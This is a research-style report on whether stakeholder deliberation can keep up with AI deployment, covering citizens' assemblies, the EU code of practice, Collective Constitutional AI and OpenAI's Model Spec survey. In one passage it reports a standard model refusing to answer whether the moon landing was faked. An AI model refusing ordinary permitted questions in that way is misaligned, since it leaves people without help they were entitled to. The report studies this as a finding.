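# Whether stakeholder deliberation can keep pace with AI deployment

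## What dialogical alignment is and how stakeholders deliberate

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. It is difficult technically, because engineers must get a system to hold to its intended goals, and ethically and politically, because people disagree about what those goals should be.

Dialogical alignment is an approach to the ethical and political part of AI alignment. Its supporters doubt that any developer or philosopher can determine the right values in advance. They think the people an AI system affects, its stakeholders, should decide what it values and does through ongoing discussion, and should revisit those decisions as the system and its uses change. The main practical objection is that discussion is too slow and discussion groups are too small to keep up with developers, who run many AI systems, change them often and let them make vast numbers of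 decisions. How serious this objection is depends on what the discussion is for.

### Monological and dialogical reasoning

Much of the vocabulary comes from Gray Cox, a philosopher at the College of the Atlantic. *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (Cox, 2026) contrasts monological with dialogical reasoning. A monological reasoner works alone, applying rules to fixed premises and definitions to reach a conclusion. Other people's opinions can enter this reasoning only as data. In dialogical reasoning, several parties meet, negotiate what their terms mean, and may all leave with new views. Cox thinks they should reach a real agreement, or an insight that none of them had at the start, and doesn't count winning the argument or splitting the difference as success.

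Suppose a county wants software that ranks applications for housing aid fairly. A monological designer picks a definition of fairness, such as equal error rates across ethnic groups, and builds software to satisfy it. A designer who first talked with applicants and caseworkers might learn that applicants care most about a chance to explain an unusual record, which the definition leaves out. The designer, applicants and caseworkers would then have to rewrite the definition before anyone built the software.

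Cox faults the best-known alignment methods for treating the AI system as an object to control. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. These people never need to speak to each other. But the criticism is limited, because a dialogue has to end in something definite, such as a rule, before engineers can use it, and applying a rule is monological work. People still dispute where the rules should come from and how often they should be open to revision.

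Cox's own proposal is a framework called Viral Collaborative Wisdom. "Viral" refers to how the practice is meant to spread, and "collaborative" to a kind of dialogue that goes deeper than strategic coordination. Most of its parts come from peace studies, the academic field concerned with how conflicts end:

- From Roger Fisher and William Ury's work on negotiation, Cox takes the distinction between positions (what people say they want) and interests (why they want it). One resident may demand that officials never use AI to answer letters, while another would settle for a notice saying that they had. Both may simply want to know that a person has read what they wrote. A procedure that Cox calls the Interest Excavation Algorithm starts from stakeholders' stated views and keeps digging for interests of this sort, instead of adding the views up.
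- John Paul Lederach's work on conflict transformation contributes the aim of changing the relationships that produce a conflict, which makes alignment a process without an end point.
- Gandhi's satyagraha becomes a method of learning about values: people act on their best current understanding and take the consequences as information for revising it.
- Elinor Ostrom studied how communities govern shared resources, and Cox draws on Ostrom's research for the idea of several centres of authority that govern at once.
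- Martin Buber's philosophy of dialogue underlies the demand that each party treat the other as someone to meet, and not as a thing to analyse.

Cox extends that last demand to AI systems, which would be participants in the relationship. Cox argues that they have selfish reasons to keep human communities flourishing, because those communities are a source of data for revising the systems' training. A reader can reject this argument and still accept the rest of the framework, because the case for stakeholders talking to one another does not depend on what AI systems want. Cox does not claim to have validated the framework. The 2026 paper has three AI models debate it, but is mainly about the debating method.

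### One user or many stakeholders

The word "dialogue" also has a narrower use in alignment research. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2022) proposes conversations between one user and one support agent, meaning software that helps a person exercise, eat better or take medicine. In the paper's example, John has given the agent an exercise schedule that he no longer likes. An agent working from the old information would keep sending the wrong reminders. In an alignment dialogue, John complains, the agent asks whether he has lost his motivation, he explains that he wants more variety, and the agent adds swimming. Chen and colleagues prefer talk to behavioural data here because the data show what John does now, while the agent is meant to help him do something else.

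John's swimming affects only John, so Chen and colleagues consider only individual values. Such conversations also scale fairly easily, because each new user supplies the time for their own. Neither point holds once a system affects people with opposed interests. A camera that reads licence plates serves the police but records everyone who drives past, so a conversation between the software and one officer could not settle what data the camera may keep. Cox (2023) makes a related point about power in *Smarter planet or wiser earth?*: an AI system that is friendly to its owner is little comfort if the owner is a rogue state or a ruthless corporation.

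The rest of this report is about dialogue among many stakeholders, where the problem of pace arises. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" is different. It is a training method in which a model reasons over written rules before it answers, and no stakeholders take part.

### Why not hold a poll?

In stakeholder deliberation, people affected by a decision exchange reasons, may change their minds, and reach a recommendation or decision. A poll, though cheaper, quicker and able to reach thousands, collects only the opinions people already hold, as choices among options somebody else wrote. Joe Edelman, who works on ways of finding out what people value, applied this complaint to votes and purchases in The Jim Rutt Show's *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*. A choice between two presidential candidates or two brands of toothpaste reveals something about party loyalty or flavour, but very little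 about how a person wants to live.

People who deliberate have to give reasons, which others can answer, so views can change. The proposals can change too, because a group that dislikes every option can write another one, which poll respondents cannot do. This matters more for AI than for, say, property tax, since many people have had no occasion to form a considered view of AI.

Defenders also argue that deliberation gives the losing side some grounds for accepting the result, because they have heard the other side's reasons and had a chance to rebut them. They would learn from a poll only that the other side was larger. A decision has legitimacy when the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it. The argument works best for those who took part. Everyone else needs a different reason to accept the decision, perhaps that people like them were present,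 so legitimacy depends heavily on how organisers choose the participants.

### The Snohomish County assembly

One established method is the citizens' assembly, or civic assembly, in which residents chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Members answer a specific question that involves trade-offs, such as Lexington, Kentucky's question of whether to change the pay of city council members (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). In 2026 Snohomish County, in the Seattle metropolitan area, asked an assembly how the county government should use AI.

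The idea came partly from 2025 reporting by the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, which revealed that city officials in the region had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use a civic assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

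The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes how Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to randomly draw a representative sample of 40 people from those who replied. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly, reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped form the final recommendations. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours. The lottery matched the county on age, gender, race and geography, but it could not remove the effect of people choosing to volunteer, and at least one member said she had come because she was "very against AI".

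The sessions took three weekends in May and June. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account. Members first heard presentations from specialists in technology, law and government, and questioned them. Some members had arrived unsure what a large language model was, while others worked with AI professionally. In small groups, they then read a list of the AI tools the county already had, including licence-plate cameras, Microsoft Copilot and a program that suggests questions to 911 operators during calls. Several were surprised, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools. No county employee spoke to the members, because the county executive had kept staff away to protect the independence of the process. Several members and one of the sponsoring councillors regretted that decision.

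On the second weekend, members acted out scenes, such as a caller having a heart attack and struggling to make an AI phone system understand. They then pinned draft proposals to the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system that an audit found wrong more than 15% of the time, while others thought 5% was a better limit. Some wanted staff to disclose when they had used AI to answer an email, and others wanted to ban its use for email.

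Members voted anonymously by phone on the third weekend, and a proposal needed 80% to pass. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the members' collective work at more than 1,000 hours (29 people at 40 hours each is 1,160). In the argument over email, members sided with disclosure. They also asked that humans always make the final decision, that residents have legal recourse if their data leak, and that the county set up a "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or classes of job, got 79% and failed, by a single vote if all 29 members voted.

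The claims for deliberation find some support here, since some members changed their views. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had come to help the county get the most out of AI, said he now gave weight to social and equity concerns he had not considered before. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to "basically just stop everything", came to see uses for AI such as translation. These accounts show that people can change their minds in such a setting, but not how often they do, because they are statements to reporters by a few of the members who stayed to the end, and 11 of the 40 did not stay.

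The record is mixed on whether participants accept outcomes that go against them. Jessica Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental cost of data centres. The organisers answered that they had to keep the group to the question on which the council wanted guidance (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental proposals in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

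The process was also less purely dialogical than Cox's ideal. A facilitator praised it for forcing people to compromise, which Cox does not count as success, and it ended with a vote. In practice, deliberation seems to need dialogue to form the proposals and a vote to conclude the process.

The recommendations are advisory. Members presented their report on July 8, and the council recognized it (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Councillor Jared Mead, a sponsor of the project, told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt every proposal but that filing them away would be disappointing.

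### Three senses of scale

Critics who say a process like this does not scale may have any of three problems in mind, and solving one won't necessarily help with the others.

They may mean the number of participants. Twenty-nine people deliberated for a county of more than 870,000, or about one resident in 30,000. Giving every resident the same 40 hours would take about 35 million hours, and the residents could no longer deliberate as a single group.

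Keeping pace may mean keeping up with the number of decisions. The assembly wrote general rules and judged no individual cases. Barrett and Greene record one rule that a county employee should check by hand any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and apply the rule in each case. The gap between general rules and individual decisions widens with foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which many applications are built, because a single choice about how such a model behaves can affect uses that no assembly has discussed.

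The concern may also be speed. About a year passed between the council's vote and the final report. The sessions took only five weeks, from May 2 to June 7, and began at least nine months after the vote. A county that kept an assembly ready to meet could therefore save much of that time without shortening the discussion. Members still expected AI to outpace their report. One of them, Mhindra Lukka, told KNKX that new issues the assembly had not had time to consider would probably emerge, and that the oversight board should continue the work by classifying each AI system by risk and deciding how to audit it.

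## The case that dialogue cannot keep pace with deployment

Supporters of stakeholder deliberation ask for a great deal. In *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, Cooper (2023) argues that people who use a large language model should be able to deliberate with one another and with its developers about how it behaves and where companies deploy it. Cooper would also include people affected by others' use, such as teachers whose pupils have ChatGPT, and thinks no small group of developers can foresee the risks to so many professions and societies. Cooper does not count ChatGPT's feedback buttons as deliberation, because users press them alone.

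Critics can accept all of this and still think the plan is hopeless, because the conversation Cooper wants would have to include more people, cover more decisions and move faster than any people have managed so far.

### Too many people to hear

In a group of about ten, everyone can learn what everyone else thinks and respond to it. People revise their views as they listen, others respond to the revised views, and a moderator who has heard everything can pick out the points worth pursuing. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue that this process breaks down as a group grows, because each new participant adds a perspective for everyone else to consider. With even a few hundred people, they write, nobody has time to consider every perspective, the moderator loses track, and the discussion stops. Konya has a commercial interest in the problem, since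 he works for Remesh, which makes software for large online discussions, but simple arithmetic supports the claim.

Suppose participants speak one at a time for ten minutes each, and each of them then gives every other participant a one-minute reply. For *n* people, the speeches take 10*n* minutes and the replies take *n*(*n* − 1) minutes. If the meeting ran day and night, it would last this long:

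| Participants | Speeches | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 26 hours |
| 300 | 50 hours | 62 days |
| 1,000 | 167 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19 years | 1.9 million years |

An assembly of 40 people, the size Snohomish County planned, could fit the speeches and replies into its 40 hours and have about seven hours left to hear experts and vote. An assembly of 300 could not finish the speeches in that time.

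Writing helps because everyone can write at once, but each person still has to read what the others wrote. At a minute per contribution, reading a thousand contributions takes 17 hours and reading a million takes almost two years. A thousand determined people could therefore manage one round. But the purpose of deliberating is for people to change their minds and write again, and each further round would take another 17 hours.

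Organisers can also split people into small groups. A million people in groups of ten could each speak for ten minutes and finish in under two hours, but each would hear only nine others. Somebody would then have to combine the conclusions of 100,000 groups, and would have a large say in the result. The traditional solution is to let a few people deliberate for everyone else. Konya and colleagues point out that this can undermine a process's legitimacy and produce decisions that the wider public does not want.

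The political scientist James Fishkin describes the underlying difficulty as a trilemma, meaning a choice among three goods in which securing two tends to cost the third. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, list the three as political equality (each person's voice counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (those taking part think the matter through). Familiar institutions each give up one of them:

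- A mass vote has participation and equality, but most voters do not study the question. Fishkin explains this by incentives: one vote among millions will almost never change the result, so a busy person has little reason to spend weekends preparing to cast it.
- An open online forum can combine participation with deliberation, but people with more time, better access or an organisation behind them dominate it.
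- An assembly chosen by lot gives everyone an equal chance of selection and gives its members time to think, but leaves nearly everyone out.

Snohomish County took the last of these options, though its reliance on volunteers cost it some of the equality.

The trilemma describes existing institutions, and nobody has proved that it holds for every possible one. Fishkin thinks there is a way out. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay citizens to meet in gatherings of about 500 and discuss public questions in groups of a dozen or so. The usual objection is cost, which online meetings would reduce. But even a full day of national deliberation would cover only a few questions.

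### Too many decisions to discuss

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app has since passed a billion as well.

OpenAI's most recent official count of ChatGPT messages dates from July 2025. According to the software company Panto, an OpenAI research paper put the total that month at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users. That is about 2.6 billion a day, or 30,000 a second. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives a rounded 2.5 billion a day as the latest figure OpenAI has disclosed. If each user still sends as many messages, a billion users would send about 3.7 billion a day.

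The Snohomish assembly approved 35 recommendations in five weeks of sessions. At the 2025 rate, people send ChatGPT about 90 billion messages in five weeks. A panel could not keep up even by checking a sample. One message in a million is about 2,600 a day, and a panel that discussed each for ten minutes would need 430 hours to get through a single day's sample. Keeping up with the sample from this one company's product would take 54 panels, each sitting for eight hours every day of the year.

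These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because most messages, like a request for a recipe, raise no question that strangers need to settle. They understate it in another, because a person can give an AI agent one instruction that sets off a long series of actions, such as searching files, writing to people and buying things, and any of these may affect somebody who never sent a message. Businesses also run AI inside their own software, which a count of ChatGPT messages leaves out. Rijo reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for such customers. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so they measure the amount of text and not the number of decisions, but the figure had risen by 40% in three months, a rate that would nearly quadruple it in a year.

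Deliberation is scarce by comparison. *Key trends*, Česnulaitytė's review for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, covers 289 deliberative processes that public authorities held between 1986 and October 2019. Each chose participants at random and had them meet in person for at least a day. About 25 a year took place in the last four years of that period, and only twelve of the 289 dealt with more than one policy question at a time. The collection has since grown to 733 cases from 1979 to 2023, according to the OECD's *Innovative citizen participation*. At one question each, these would cover fewer than a thousand questions on all subjects in 44 years.

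Money is part of the reason. Česnulaitytė puts the average cost of a full citizens' assembly at about €1.8 million, although a citizens' jury, which is smaller and shorter, averages about €67,000.

Organisers also cannot tell whom to invite to deliberations about foundation models. An assembly on licence-plate cameras can consult drivers and police officers, but nobody can list everyone a general-purpose model will affect. Some researchers think this puts a "participatory ceiling" on stakeholders' influence over such a model.

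### Too slow for the release schedule

Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, gives average durations for the main types of process, from data collected up to 2019:

| Type of process | Participants | Days of meetings | First to last meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks |
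| Deliberative Poll | 226 | 1.6 | under a week |

The figures for assemblies come from only six cases, which dealt with unusually hard subjects. Ireland's 2016–2018 assembly, for example, had 100 members and considered five issues, including abortion and climate change. Snohomish County's assembly looks closer in size and length to what the OECD calls a jury or panel. Chwalisz, also writing for the OECD, reports that the average process across all types has 3.7 days of meetings over 6.6 weeks.

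These durations leave out preparation. Organisers have to agree on the question, find experts, send out invitations and select participants by lottery. In the cases where Chwalisz had data on preparation time, it was at least 5 weeks in almost every case and 12 weeks or more in about half. A 5-week jury with 12 weeks of preparation takes 17 weeks, and the government that commissioned it still has to read the report and act.

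AI developers can release several models in the time one deliberation takes. On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). At that rate, the company would release about ten models during the 17-week jury and about 27 during an average citizens' assembly.

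Seven busy weeks may not be typical, and a new model does not always raise a new question. Snohomish members asked that a human always make the final decision, and that request makes just as much sense for newer models. Release dates are also a poor guide to how quickly people and institutions adopt AI, and researchers disagree about that pace. The comparison matters most when a model can do something the participants never considered. For instance, an assembly might decide that staff must disclose when AI has drafted an email, then find a year later that the county's software reads residents' emails, changes their records and closes their cases by itself. The disclosure rule would still apply, but it would no longer address what worries residents most.

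### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has tried to write rules for general-purpose AI with many stakeholders and a deadline. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations for companies that provide general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies could follow voluntarily to show that they complied. The code's drafters had at most a year to finish it before the obligations applied.

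The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out a schedule for the code to be ready by May 2025. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included model developers, companies that build on the models, rights holders, civil society groups and academics. The Commission's AI Office divided them into four working groups and appointed independent experts to chair each group. After each draft, participants could comment at a meeting or in writing within two weeks.

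The early drafts came quickly. The experts published the first on 14 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*, and the second on 19 December. The third followed on 11 March 2025. The drafters had meant to finish in May, but the code appeared on 10 July, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It was six to ten weeks late, depending on whether one counts from the end or the beginning of May. The process took 40 weeks from the opening session, and companies had 23 days to study the code before the obligations began to apply.

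Developers kept releasing models during those 40 weeks of drafting. In that time, models that work through a problem at length before answering went from a novelty to a standard product. OpenAI released the full version of o1, one such model, and then its successor o3. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.

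The process also supports Konya and colleagues' point about numbers. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) states, and everyone else sent them comments. The thousand people involved did not hold a discussion with one another. CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, published the organisers' closing tallies of more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings, and over 1,600 responses to the three drafts. Participation was broad by the standards of lawmaking, but it was not equal. People joined by answering a call, many came from professional organisations, and model providers had workshops with the chairs in addition to the general meetings.

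Critics of deliberation should be careful with this case, however. The dates do not show how much of the delay came from consultation and how much from disagreement that any drafters would have faced. The code was also ready shortly before the obligations applied, and models already on the market had two more years to comply. Above all, the new models did not make the code useless, because its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security apply to general-purpose models as a class, including ones that did not exist when the drafting started.

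### One supply of human time

The objection is strongest when critics put the three problems together, because the usual remedy for each makes another worse. Organisers who invite more people need more time to hear them. To get an answer faster, they can invite fewer people or ask about less. If they add questions, the same participants have to stay longer or think less about each one. Deliberation also depends on the free time of ordinary people, which hardly grows, while a company that wants its AI to do more can buy more computers. Someone willing to give 40 hours a year could take part in one process like Snohomish County's each year.

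Developers and researchers already cope with a shortage of time and money by asking stakeholders for less. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on 80 research papers about projects that described themselves as participatory AI, and on interviews with 12 of the researchers. Most projects consulted stakeholders about details of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions. The researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Some used other people or algorithms as stand-ins for the stakeholders. Most of these teams were building a system for one purpose, so a company with a general-purpose model and a release date will probably find participation harder.

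AI models raise the same objection when asked to criticise dialogical alignment. In the January 2026 experiment, Cox had Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o debate Viral Collaborative Wisdom in pairs, with one model defending the framework and the other criticising it. Each model took each role against each of the others, giving six pairings of 12 messages each. A separate copy of Claude assessed and summarised the exchanges. Three objections came up repeatedly: that nobody could tell real dialogue from a good simulation of it, that dialogue would not scale, and that biases in the models' training data would persist. On scale, GPT-4o wrote that engaging many stakeholders in real time might take a prohibitive amount of computing.

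Cox's experiment shows at most that models trained on human writing readily raise the worry that dialogue cannot keep pace with deployment, and that Cox takes it seriously enough to list it as a priority for further work. It does not measure whether dialogue can scale. Cox told the critics to look for fundamental flaws and stay sceptical, so they were likely to raise such an obvious one. Cox also gave every model a briefing of almost 5,000 words that included replies to common objections, which may have suggested some of the objections to them. It is also unclear which model pressed the point hardest, since Cox credits Gemini in the abstract but quotes GPT-4o in the results.

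GPT-4o's version of the worry is the less serious one, because computing is the part of a dialogue that companies can buy more of. The 72 messages came to about 577,000 characters. Models can produce that much text very quickly, but a person would need most of a working day to read it.

### One deliberation can govern many decisions

The argument about the number of decisions is the weakest part of the objection, because people do not have to discuss each decision separately if they can agree on a rule that covers them all.

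Tessler and colleagues describe how public consultation changed the way donated kidneys are allocated in the United States. In the early 2000s, the system ranked patients by how long they had waited and how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Critics objected that it might treat older people and some demographic groups unfairly, and that it overlooked how urgently different patients needed a kidney. Repeated rounds of public consultation with patients, doctors and advocates led to a new formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it. Such a formula can rank the candidates for every available kidney without another consultation for each patient.

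A large number of decisions can even be a reason to deliberate, because the cost is spread across them. If a citizens' assembly at the average price of €1.8 million settled one rule for how ChatGPT behaves, and the rule lasted only a day, the assembly would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per message sent that day. Few companies would consider that too expensive for an important rule.

The kidney process also took 20 years, a problem this reply leaves unresolved. Patients who needed a transplant in the meantime remained subject to the old formula, and some died. The consultation was still worth finishing because the question had not changed, since there were still too few kidneys for the people who needed them. Questions about AI may not stay the same for so long. Critics therefore have to rest their case on how many different questions AI raises and how soon new ones replace them.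 An assembly that takes a year can govern billions of decisions if its answers stay useful for a decade, but if they go out of date in a month, another assembly cannot replace them in time.

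## Agreeing on written principles and letting AI apply them

To get around the shortage of deliberation, people could meet once, or every few years, to agree on general principles, and AI models could apply those principles to every case in between. The new kidney formula works this way too, but a computer can calculate its result, which isn't possible for a principle like "be respectful." Supporters of written principles think a language model can work out what such a principle requires, because it can apply an ordinary sentence to situations that the people who wrote it never considered.

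Anthropic published the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. The model writes two answers to a prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the list, and training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the answers instead, and the values that guide them are not written down. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list much more easily. The Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco research organisation, proposed that the public could also write the principles. Its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the two organisations tried this in 2023.

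### Collective Constitutional AI

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the company's tools did not cover. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data.

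Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants generally had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not bring about, which left 275 statements.

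To choose among these, they used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants by how they had voted and found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group has the support of about three-quarters of all participants, but it scores only 0.38. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77. The researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should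 be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this kind of collective process involves majority rule. The scoring partly protects against this, because a large group cannot push a statement through against strong opposition from the other group. But it does little for a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. If 2% of participants had a rare disability and all of them opposed a statement, the statement's score would hardly change.

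The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to aim for than behaviour to avoid.

The models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. People who chatted with both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, including disability. The two also handled some topics differently. When the researchers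 asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

On opinion-survey questions, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans, and this held for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give opinions more often, probably as a result of participants asking for impartiality. A model can therefore behave as the public wants an AI to behave while giving answers that match the public's own opinions less closely.

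The researchers who ran the experiment had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted a year later that the question still needed investigating. They also included each principle independently, which left the model to resolve any conflicts between them. A participant could vote for both "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" and the ban on racist statements without saying what should happen when a user asks for a racist joke.

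The public process had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said one new principle in Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights, came from that process.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI first published its written principles, the Model Spec, in 2024. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies of public input with around 1,000 people, and in August 2025 the company published the results of a survey in *Collective alignment*.

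OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from an AI, and each prompt came with four possible answers. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then gave the Spec to a model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to the Spec.

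On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI concedes that another model might interpret it differently. Developers had also trained this model on human preference data, which could have raised the figure by making the model's rankings more like people's, regardless of what the Spec required.

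OpenAI used two methods to find possible changes to the Spec in the largest disagreements. A reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to those of participants. A researcher also read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher was slower but caught things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

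OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some changes, put off others, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company's updates included guidance on political content. The reviewers also considered dangers that participants had not been in a position to see, such as whether a more permissive rule would enable large-scale voter manipulation. Participants had judged erotica, for example, without weighing children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant.

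OpenAI called the survey a first step and said it wanted to include more people, but it does not appear to have run another round. When it revised the Spec in October 2026, it asked readers where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

### Moral graph elicitation

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to find the values behind people's stated opinions in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Their study used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about how an AI should respond and kept asking why, much as Cox's Interest Excavation Algorithm would. It then drafted a short card describing the value behind the participant's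 answer.

Participants then looked at pairs of cards from other people and judged whether someone who moved from one value to the other in that situation would have become wiser. These judgments link the cards in a network called the "moral graph", which ranks highest the values that many people consider wiser. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked the wisest.

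These are high figures for a subject like abortion, but they come from people who had just spent time being listened to. Someone who only reads the resulting principles may feel differently. The paper also doesn't train a model on the graph it produces.

### Collecting opinions or exchanging reasons

None of the three exercises was stakeholder deliberation in the full sense. OpenAI's participants worked alone and saw only answers that models had written. On Polis, people saw and voted on one another's statements, so ideas could spread, but nobody could ask a statement's author what they meant. Moral graph elicitation came closest to an exchange because participants had to explain themselves and consider other people's values, but they talked with a machine rather than with one another.

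Huang and colleagues say that letting participants deliberate might yield a more reflective public voice. Critics go further and charge that rule-setting exercises give participants little power. For the argument about pace, the exercises show that organisers can collect a thousand people's views on AI behaviour and that a developer can train a model on the result. They don't show whether the principles would differ if people had discussed them first. The Snohomish County assembly did discuss its rules, but it wrote them for a county government, not for training a model.

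### Whether principles settle new cases

The approach depends on how models handle cases that nobody discussed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where written principles give no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

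Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of the about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the four companies want different things from their models. The more telling comparison covers five OpenAI models that the company had trained to follow the same Model Spec. Three AI models, one of which was also among the five, read the Spec and judged, by majority vote, whether each answer complied. The table shows how often they flagged answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, in samples of 1,000 scenarios:

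| Scenarios | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| All twelve models disagree strongly | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The first row is fairly encouraging. Each scenario sets two values against each other, and all five models still passed in three-quarters of them. Ordinary requests should go better. But ChatGPT handles so many messages that even rare problems occur often. If one in a thousand of the 2.6 billion messages people sent it each day in 2025 posed a conflict like these, there would have been 2.6 million such conflicts a day.

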